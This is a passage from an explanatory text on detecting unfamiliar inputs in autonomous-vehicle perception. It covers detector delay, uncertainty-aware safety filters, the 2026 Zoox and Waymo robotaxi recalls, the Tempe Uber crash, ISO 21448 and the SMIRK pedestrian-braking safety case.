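The proof also requires the alarm to come no later than the first excessive error, but a guard that combines several frames takes time to raise it. Cai and Koutsoukos, at Vanderbilt University, measured this delay for a simulated emergency braking system. The car approached a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away as the rain grew heavier. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain became heavier than any in the training data.

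The first detector tested uses a generative network to reconstruct each image and measures the reconstruction error, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. The second measures how far an image's features are from the centre of the features of familiar images. Each also had a version that gives more weight to the parts of the image that most affect the distance estimate.

The average delay was 12 to 24 frames, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, depending on the detector and its settings. At 95 km/h, the car travels 16 to 32 metres in that time. In one set of tests, the detectors caught the rain in all 92 runs and gave at most two false alarms in the other 108. In another, with settings chosen to give no false alarms, some versions missed the rain in one or two of the 92 runs. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that gave short delays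 and few false alarms, and they don't mention using separate runs for tuning.

Not all of the delay is dangerous, because the researchers counted it from the moment the rain exceeded the training range, when the distance estimate was still accurate. The weighted versions took longer on average, partly because they responded less to rain that hardly affected the estimate. But in one run from the earlier version of the study, *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, the error in the estimate reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the one in front. For the delay measurements, the researchers stopped each simulation at the alarm, so the results do not show whether braking then would have prevented a collision.

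A controller can allow for the delay by keeping a larger gap. In the first braking example, the car needed 19 metres at 54 km/h, including 1 metre for perception error. If perception can fail for 0.6 to 1.2 seconds without warning, the car needs another 9 to 18 metres, or 28 to 37 in total. *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (2021) also treats safe braking as depending jointly on distance, speed and the detector's threshold.

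Computing the score also takes time. The reconstruction detector needed about 65 milliseconds per frame when it generated 20 reconstructions, but a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds, so it could not have kept up on the study's computer. A detector may also compete with the perception network for the same processor. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, point out that giving the detector more time can make it more accurate but leaves less time for the network. They chose the settings of both together, which reduced the risk in their model of a braking system by 42.3% without using more computing resources.

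### Staying out of unfamiliar states

A system can avoid some late alarms by staying out of unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that checks each action before a robot carries it out. The filter uses a world model, a network that predicts the result of each possible action.

Such predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one example, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden area. When the model had to predict a path into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead. An ordinary filter would therefore classify the path as safe.

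Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state and measure their disagreement, u. They then calculate a safety margin for each predicted state:

margin = min( known margin, κ(ε − u) )

The known margin is negative for the kinds of failure in the training data, ε is the largest acceptable disagreement, and κ is a positive scaling factor. If the known margin is 0.5, κ and ε are both 1, and the disagreement is 1.3, the margin is −0.3. The filter therefore treats the state as a failure, although the state doesn't resemble any known failure.

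The filter also estimates the lowest margin the robot would encounter after an action, assuming it makes the safest choices from then on. If that value is too low, the filter replaces the action with the safest one available, so it can intervene while the robot still has a familiar way out.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

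| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Also avoids unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Same, but u includes random variation | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Treating unfamiliar states as failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%, but the filter replaced five times as many actions and the robot left more tasks unfinished. The last version reduced failures slightly further, but it also avoided states that were merely hard to predict precisely, and the robot left more than a quarter of its tasks unfinished.

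Seo and colleagues guarantee only that the filter rarely mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, not that the robot is safe. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs while it operates. A similar filter might keep a car from driving into a fog bank that its model could predict, but it could not prevent a disturbance such as a horse stepping onto the road.

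## Robotaxis in smoke and closed lanes

A road can be unfamiliar to a network even when it contains no object, such as a horse, that the network has no class for. In 2026, two American robotaxi companies, Amazon's Zoox and Alphabet's Waymo, recalled their driving software after a Zoox car drove into smoke and Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes. The best evidence comes from the recall reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The companies write these reports themselves and give little detail about causes.

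### The fire scene

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox reports that an empty Zoox car came upon heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had marked with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a Zoox employee, and emergency crews placed cones across two of the three lanes. Barmann's *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (2026) includes a correction from Zoox that this guidance is different from remote control. The recall report does not name the place, but The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* puts it in Las Vegas.

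Zoox told the regulator about the event on 25 June and decided on 7 July to recall the software in 105 cars. When it filed the first version of its report with NHTSA on 8 July, it had no software remedy ready. In the meantime, it strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. It released a software update to all affected cars on 15 July. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind.

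The report describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. Zoox left the space for the cause blank in both versions of the report, although it had spent more than two weeks investigating. It wrote that the update improves an existing ability to detect smoke, so its engineers had anticipated smoke before the fire.

The hard braking shows that the car reacted to something after it drove in, but Zoox did not explain what. The car may have detected the smoke late or detected an obstacle inside it. Either way, a car that can't see through smoke has to slow down before it enters. If it can see only 12 metres ahead inside the smoke, the braking figures from the first section, including 1 metre for perception error, show that it can stop within that distance only from 41 km/h or less, so 54 km/h is too fast.

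Stopping inside the smoke is a doubtful fallback, because the car may block a fire engine. Zoox listed impeding emergency crews among the risks of the defect. According to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the head of NHTSA wrote to robotaxi companies that the agency had documented multiple cases of their cars driving into active emergency scenes.

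### Closed lanes, before and after an update

Waymo recalled its software twice in 2026 because of closed freeway lanes. The first recall covered 3,871 cars and followed 13 entries into construction zones, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, its cars did not recognise signs showing that a ramp was closed. In the San Francisco Bay Area, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said that in the Bay Area the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

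The June update was meant to correct both faults and to slow the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and to let remote staff help a car that had entered one.

More cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. The second recall report, 26E086, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three cars then entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, on 9 November according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

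| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving, then changed its operations |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway rides, filed the second recall on 19 November |

A spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). This may be a separate event from before the update, or the same event with a different date.

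The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, starting on 11 November. It also cited an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The second recall covers 4,488 cars. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reports that, as of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

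The counts show that neither update solved the problem, but they are not enough to tell whether either one made entries rarer, because that depends on how many closures the cars encountered in each period. By the autumn, Waymo had already studied the hazard of closed lanes and tried to correct it.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The review by Bansal and colleagues describes this crash, in which the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian.

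The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 70 km/h. By the formula in the first section, it needed about 30 metres to stop. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

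A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres in three seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. Software that keeps her past positions can predict that she will walk in front of the car. If it discards them each time it changes her label, it may treat her as a stationary object in the next lane.

People and bicycles are both known classes for driving software. A novelty detector that checked each frame separately might have accepted "vehicle" in one frame and "bicycle" in the next, each with a low novelty score. Voting over several frames would not have helped, because it counts rejections and there might have been none. A check on whether an object keeps the same label would have been more likely to catch the problem.

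The investigators also found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the woman's position on the road mattered as well as her appearance.

### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement

Smoke removes contrast and hides objects, so the image contains less information about the road. A detector that examines the whole image has a reasonable chance of flagging this. In the landing tests by Dario and colleagues, a monitor of simple image properties rejected most images in medium fog, though it missed a moderate blur. Certified control should also respond well to thick smoke, because the smoke scatters laser light and the controller could not collect the readings it needs to show that the lane is clear.

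Traffic cones are familiar objects and do not blur the camera image, but their arrangement can change where the car may drive. Six cones along the edge of a lane mark a boundary for the car to follow, while the same six in a diagonal line across the lane close it. Suppose a detector scores each cone separately for novelty and gives each a 0.12. With a threshold of 0.40, it accepts every cone in both scenes.

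The rules of probability show what such a detector leaves out. Write o₁ to oₙ for the elements of a scene, such as the objects in it and the speed of the car. Then

log p(o₁, …, oₙ) = Σᵢ log p(oᵢ) + log [ p(o₁, …, oₙ) / ∏ᵢ p(oᵢ) ]

The sum covers each element separately, while the last term depends on how often the elements occur together compared with how often they would by chance. Suppose a row of cones crosses the lane just ahead in 1% of training scenes, and the car is travelling at full speed in 50%. By chance, both would be true in one scene in 200. But drivers slow down or change lanes for cones, so suppose both are true in only one scene in 100,000. The last term is then log(1/500), or −6.2, and a detector that scores each element separately ignores it.

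A detector could include this term, but it would also flag harmless combinations. With 50 kinds of object there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, and many of these will be missing from the training data only because they are rare. A sofa on a trailer behind a tractor, for example, is unusual but needs no special response. The detector would also need features that preserve how objects are arranged, and training a network only to name objects does little to encourage such features.

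Roadworks may not be rare in the training data. If the data contain thousands of closures, a scene with a closed lane is familiar as a whole, and even a perfect novelty detector would accept it. The error would then count against the Generalisation premise, as with the pedestrian half hidden by a van.

An arrangement can also extend over time. Waymo's other November recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The camera may then have shown an ordinary junction, and the car needed the earlier frames to infer that the officer's signal still applied.

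### A clear lane that the car should not enter

The guards based on physical evidence would work well in smoke but may not help with cones. The lane beyond the cones can be empty, so lidar readings from it would satisfy the monitor in certified control. The car could also measure its distance to every cone correctly, which would keep perception error within the limit in the Bound premise. The controller's proof of obstacle avoidance would still be correct while the car drove at speed through a place where people work on foot.

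In that case the fault is in the property that the engineers proved. They would need to add a requirement to stay out of closed lanes, but "closed lane" is about as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Crews close lanes with cones, barrels, signs or parked trucks, and cones sometimes fall over.

Road authorities know about planned closures in advance, and a car that receives their locations can avoid them without having to recognise cones. Waymo's June changes included measures of this kind. Its ban on freeway driving goes further by removing freeways from the operational design domain, but this means Waymo can't offer freeway rides. Neither measure would cover an unplanned closure on a city street.

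### Where the failures occurred

Another Waymo recall shows that detecting a hazard is not enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo said that its cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross. A better novelty score would have made no difference in such a case, because the fault was in the car's response. The same may be true of some of the Bay Area entries, if the software recognised the cones but gave priority to another hazard.

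The public record does not show whether any of the Zoox or Waymo cars was running a novelty detector, or what the detector reported if so. Zoox's report on the smoke and Waymo's report on its first closed-lane recall mention no such detector, but reports this short might well omit one. The incidents are therefore useful as test cases for a guard, but not as evidence that an existing guard failed.

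Engineers could replay the recordings through a detector and compare its scores with those from ordinary journeys. For the smoke, the important result would be how many metres ahead of it the car was when the score crossed the threshold. For the closed lanes, they would also need recordings of roadworks that the cars handled correctly, because a detector that flagged every cone would seem to work well if tested only on the failures.

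### A patent on unrecognised objects

Amazon has applied for a patent on a system that makes a self-driving car's AI signal when something on the road is unfamiliar, according to TechNews' *Amazon 自駕車新專利* (2026), a Chinese-language article. The article appeared on 22 July, a week after Zoox released its smoke update.

The patent application does not show that Zoox's cars have such a system, that they had one in June, or that the method works. A system that flags unrecognised objects would help more with the horse than with the closed lanes, where a car could recognise every object and still misinterpret the scene.

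## Unknown hazardous scenarios under ISO 21448

A robotaxi that drives into a closed lane may have no broken sensor or programming error. It may be working as designed, but the design is not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), addresses such cases. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip.

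ISO 21448 calls a weakness of this kind a functional insufficiency. It can be in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that engineers left out, or in performance, such as a sensor range that is too short. A triggering condition turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. In the running example, the specification omits large animals, so the network has no class for them. The triggering condition is a horse seen from behind. The network places the horse 5 metres too far away, so the car brakes too late.

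The standard applies to emergency braking and to every level of automation from driver assistance to full self-driving. It excludes cyberattacks, so an argument under ISO 21448 need not cover images that an attacker has altered.

### The four areas

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
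|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crossing, for whom the car stops | Area 2: a horse, once engineers have listed it as a problem |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a tractor that nobody considered but the car handles safely | Area 3: an overturned trailer that nobody considered and the car would hit |

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, describe the process as two moves. Identifying a hazard moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and mitigating it moves it from Area 2 to Area 1. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, give a simplified flow chart, which comes down to these steps:

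1. Specify what the system should do.
2. Analyse the risks and look for conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour.
3. If a risk is unacceptable, change the design or restrict the function, and update the specification.
4. Test the known hazardous scenarios.
5. Search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the car is to meet those that remain.
6. Accept the remaining risk if it is small enough. Otherwise return to step 3.

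Developers decide what counts as small enough by setting an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. They then choose a test target that would show they had met it. Suppose the criterion is one hazardous event per million kilometres. If such events occur at random and at a steady rate, 3 million kilometres without one give 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. This test covers hazards that nobody has identified, but only for the kinds of road and weather the test cars encountered. A major software change can also make the result obsolete.

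### A second edition, and guidance on AI

The 2022 edition is still in force, but a second is in preparation. The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It has a clause on measures during operation, so its scope also extends beyond release.

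Aviation guidance is more direct about run-time checks. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, write that certification guidance requires supervision of environmental conditions during operation. They also list a check that these conditions match the training distribution. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026.

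Neither requirement specifies how well a detector must perform. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about a network.

### Unfamiliar to the network, unknown to the engineers

A novelty detector flags inputs that differ from the training data. These inputs do not necessarily belong to Area 3, because "unknown" in ISO 21448 means unknown to the developers. For example, once engineers have listed horses as a hazard, the horse is in Area 2, but its image is still out-of-distribution until they add horses to the training set.

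By contrast, the image of the pedestrian half hidden by a van is ID, but the scenario is in Area 3 if nobody has noticed that the network misses such pedestrians.

A scenario also covers more time than a single image, since ISO defines it as a sequence of scenes with the actions and events that connect them. Those connections mattered when something briefly hid a traffic officer from a Waymo car.

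Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car's behaviour as well as on the road, so adding a guard can make hazardous scenarios safe or safe ones hazardous. If the guard rejects the horse and the car slows down in time, that scenario moves to Area 1. But a guard that makes the car brake hard whenever low sun makes a clear motorway look strange creates a hazard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, gives an example of how to set an acceptable rate of false activations for emergency braking.

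### Reducing risk and finding new scenarios

Engineers can use a detector to reduce risk while the car drives, to find new scenarios in fleet data, or to argue before release that few unknown hazards remain. The last use is by far the weakest, because it depends on how often the detector misses things that nobody has identified.

A guard can reduce risk without that knowledge. Suppose a car without a guard would hit every overturned trailer it met. If the guard rejects 40% of the trailers and the fallback then prevents nine crashes in ten, the guard prevents 36% of the crashes. If it rejects only 5%, it still prevents 4.5%. An error in the estimated detection rate changes the size of the benefit, but the guard still helps if its false alarms do less harm than it prevents. Engineers can measure those false alarms on ordinary roads before release.

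The search for new scenarios can continue after release. The 2022 edition added a clause on activities during operation, including monitoring vehicles in the field and resolving problems that arise. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million kilometres a year and meets an overturned trailer once every 10 million kilometres, or ten times a year. If the detector flags each encounter independently with a probability of 40%, the chance that it flags at least one in a year is 99.4%. If the probability per encounter is only 5%, that chance is still 40%. One flagged image is enough to discover the scenario, even if the detector misses the other trailers, because a person who looks at the image can see the trailer.

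The fleet produces too many rejected images for people to review them all. At an average of 50 km/h, it drives for 2 million hours a year. With 1,800 rejected ID frames an hour, as in the earlier example of false alarms, that makes 3.6 billion frames a year. Reviewers who looked at 10,000 images a day would see about one in a thousand. They would have to select those with the highest scores, or those that coincided with sudden braking, and might never see a trailer whose score only just crossed the threshold.

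### What a silent detector shows

Suppose the test cars have finished their programme, and engineers have examined every image the detector rejected without finding a new hazard. They would like to conclude that few unknown hazards remain.

Before the tests, they believed with probability p that some unidentified type of hazard existed. If it exists, the cars met it n times, and the detector had a probability d of flagging each encounter. The probability that it flagged none is (1 − d)ⁿ, so by Bayes' rule the belief after a silent test is

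p(1 − d)ⁿ / ( p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p )

If p is 50%, d is 40% and there are two encounters, the belief falls to 0.36/1.36, or about 26%. The best detector in one ImageNet comparison flagged roughly 40% of near-OOD images. If the hazard looks so much like a known class that the detector flags it no more often than familiar objects, d may be just 5%, and the belief falls only to about 47%.

| Encounters during testing | Belief after silence, d = 40% | Belief after silence, d = 5% |
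|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 26% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 58 | Below 0.1% | 5% |

If the cars never met the hazard, the absence of alarms is not evidence against it, however good the detector is. Rare hazards come close to this case. A hazard that occurs once in 10 million kilometres has about a 90% chance of not occurring in a test of 1 million kilometres. If a perfect detector raised no alarm during that test, the estimated probability that the hazard exists would fall only from 50% to 47.5%.

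The table also assumes that engineers know d and that each encounter is an independent chance of detection. Neither is likely. A detector that gives one horse a low score will probably give a low score to the next. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that the detector flags 80% of encounters with the unknown hazard or none at all. The average is again 40%, but two silent encounters lower their belief that the hazard exists only to 34%. Further silent encounters can't lower it below 33%, because silence is not evidence against a hazard that the detector never flags.

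Engineers could measure d on horses and trailers, but those have already been identified. The tests with held-out collections showed that a detection rate measured on some outliers can be badly wrong for others. A better case for release would rely on the number of kilometres driven without hazardous behaviour, which a safety driver or an independent sensor can record even if the detector raises no alarm.

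### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues published a worked example of a safety case that includes a novelty detector. The example covers SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A Swedish group from research and industry developed SMIRK by following ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, from data requirements to a log of erroneous behaviour.

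Borg and colleagues claim a complete safety case for the machine-learning component, within a deliberately narrow ODD. The car drives on rural single-lane roads at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The two hazards they identified are missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. They considered ghost braking very hard for a driver to control, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses.

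The system brakes only if every check agrees:

1. The radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds.
2. A network called YOLOv5 reports a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. A novelty detector accepts the part of the image that contains the supposed pedestrian.
4. A set of simple rules finds nothing implausible, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.

The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It rejects the image if the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004. After one rejection, the system treats the object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter.

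In the running example, a rejection makes the car slow down, but in SMIRK it stops the system from braking. SMIRK's fallback is to leave the driver in charge, so the detector puts a pedestrian who looks unfamiliar in more danger.

### Fewer ghosts, more missed pedestrians

The simulator supplied eight human figures and five basic shapes. Borg and colleagues developed the system on three of the figures and a cylinder. A separate team then verified it on 208,884 images of three other figures, a cube and a pyramid. None of these images were used in development. The table gives the main results.

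| Requirement | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 3% of five-frame sequences within 80 metres | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone failed the requirement on false detections. Adding the detector enabled the system to reject every cube and pyramid and meet all four limits in the table. The last limit is looser than the one in the written requirements, which demand no more than one miss in 99% of sequences. The system with the detector does not meet that requirement, because it had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences.

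Within 80 metres, the detector cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Because 97% of the test images showed pedestrians, these counts do not give the balance of errors on a real road. The breakdown by pedestrian figure, which covers all distances, shows where the extra misses came from. Each figure appears in about 67,500 images.

| Figure | Missed without the detector | Missed with the detector |
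|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Nearly all of the children whom the network missed were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range that the requirements cover, although Borg and colleagues draw attention to them. All of the misses that the out-of-distribution detector added were within 50 metres of the car, and 92% of them involved the construction worker. No construction worker appeared in the development data, so the autoencoder probably reconstructed his work clothes poorly. The network could handle this covariate shift and had recognised him in almost every image, but the out-of-distribution detector rejected correct detections of him.

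The average miss rate of 3.2% is well within the limit of 7%, but in a car with this detector the risk would fall mainly on people who work on roads.

The network's largest position error for the pedestrians it detected was 12.8 centimetres, well inside the 50-centimetre limit. A proof of the controller could use such a limit in its Bound premise, but this measurement supports Generalisation only for simulated images.

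### Thirty-eight scenarios

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in motion. They divided distance, speed, direction and appearance into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations for pedestrians and 324 for shapes. They selected 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, enough to cover every pair of ranges. They also ran each scenario with its numerical settings randomly changed by up to 10%.

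The system braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23, including all four with the construction worker. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced the speed at impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting them.

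None of the shapes caused ghost braking in any of the 26 runs, counting repeats. The developers had chosen every object in those runs, so the runs were not random samples from real driving. Even if they had been, the result would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their simulated world contains only what a script puts there, so the objects other than pedestrians vary very little. Such a simulator can test Area 2 and reveal unexpected combinations of known elements, but it can't supply an object that nobody thought of.

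They concede several other weaknesses. The autoencoder could not reliably separate shapes from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. An earlier version that examined the whole image showed promise for nightfall and heavy fog but could not pick out the shapes. All the pedestrians shared one radar signature and all the shapes shared another, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results. They have not systematically analysed how the case would apply to a real car, and they say nobody should use SMIRK in one.

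### Retraining changes the evidence

A safety case describes a particular version of a network and its detector. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger et al., 2021), an earlier study from the same line of research, argued that the ISO 21448 process should lead to a safety requirement for a detector and tested how stable such a detector would be.

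Henriksson and colleagues trained two types of network on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data, saved each network after every tenth pass, and used images from Tiny ImageNet as unknowns. The two detectors, maximum softmax probability and OpenMax, improved almost linearly with the network's accuracy, but the share of unknowns they missed rose again for the most accurate versions. The researchers attribute this partly to overfitting, which makes a network overconfident on images it has not seen, and partly to overlap between the two datasets.

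The extended study added ODIN, two more networks and two more sets of unknowns. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, AUROC varied by up to 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. Poor settings might explain this for ODIN and OpenMax, but maximum softmax probability has no settings and varied too. Results also depended on the type of network. ODIN separated random noise from real images with an AUROC of 0.955 on one network and 0.055 on another, where the noise usually scored as more familiar than the real images.

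Engineers therefore have to test a guard again after retraining, as the comparison of 56 versions of one network also suggested. This is a particular problem under ISO 21448, whose process calls for design changes whenever engineers find a new hazard. After each change, any conclusion they had drawn from the detector raising no alarm would rest on a detection rate that may no longer apply.

### Koopman's criticism, and the layered reply

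Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the definitions in current standards do not suit vehicles without drivers. ISO 21448 takes its definitions of safety and risk from ISO 26262. In practice, carmakers who follow these definitions judge hazards one at a time, and nothing explicitly requires them to add up the risks. A thousand types of hazard that each occur once in 100 million kilometres would together occur once in 100,000 kilometres. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

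Koopman and Widen also object that ISO 21448 assumes developers can make their specification complete enough before release. The standard's clause on operation lets developers correct the specification later, but the decision to release still depends on an estimate of what remains unknown.

Their criticism also applies to the fallback. The standards focus on crashes, but the San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Some robotaxis interfere by stopping when they can't continue safely. ISO uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a state that reduces risk when a trip can't continue. A guard that stops the car may achieve this for the passengers but still block a fire engine.

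Koopman and Widen add that a driverless car must enforce its own ODD, and must respond safely if an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside that ODD. ISO 21448 mentions leaving the ODD in its definition of a fallback, but in its example, a driver responds. SMIRK also depends on a driver. Its developers judged a missed pedestrian to be controllable because the driver can brake.

Defenders of the standard can reply that a safety case need not rest on one detector. Engineers can combine a restricted ODD, a well-tested network, a guard, a second sensor and fleet monitoring, so that a weakness in one does not by itself make the system unsafe. This is a good answer to the complaint that novelty detectors miss too much, but its strength depends on how well the layers make up for one another's weaknesses.

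SMIRK brakes the car only when every layer's check passes. Each additional check makes ghost braking rarer and missed pedestrians more common. To protect people in the road, any one layer would have to be able to trigger braking. For example, a lidar that detects raised objects could trigger it whatever the camera detects. If the camera system misses 10% of obstacles and the lidar misses 1%, and the misses are independent, both miss only one obstacle in 1,000. If the camera also misses every obstacle that the lidar misses, both miss one in 100. Both could miss a black tyre on the road at night, because it is hard to see and reflects little laser light. Engineers can test for shared failures with tyres and other objects on their list, but for objects they haven't identified, they have to argue from how the sensors work.
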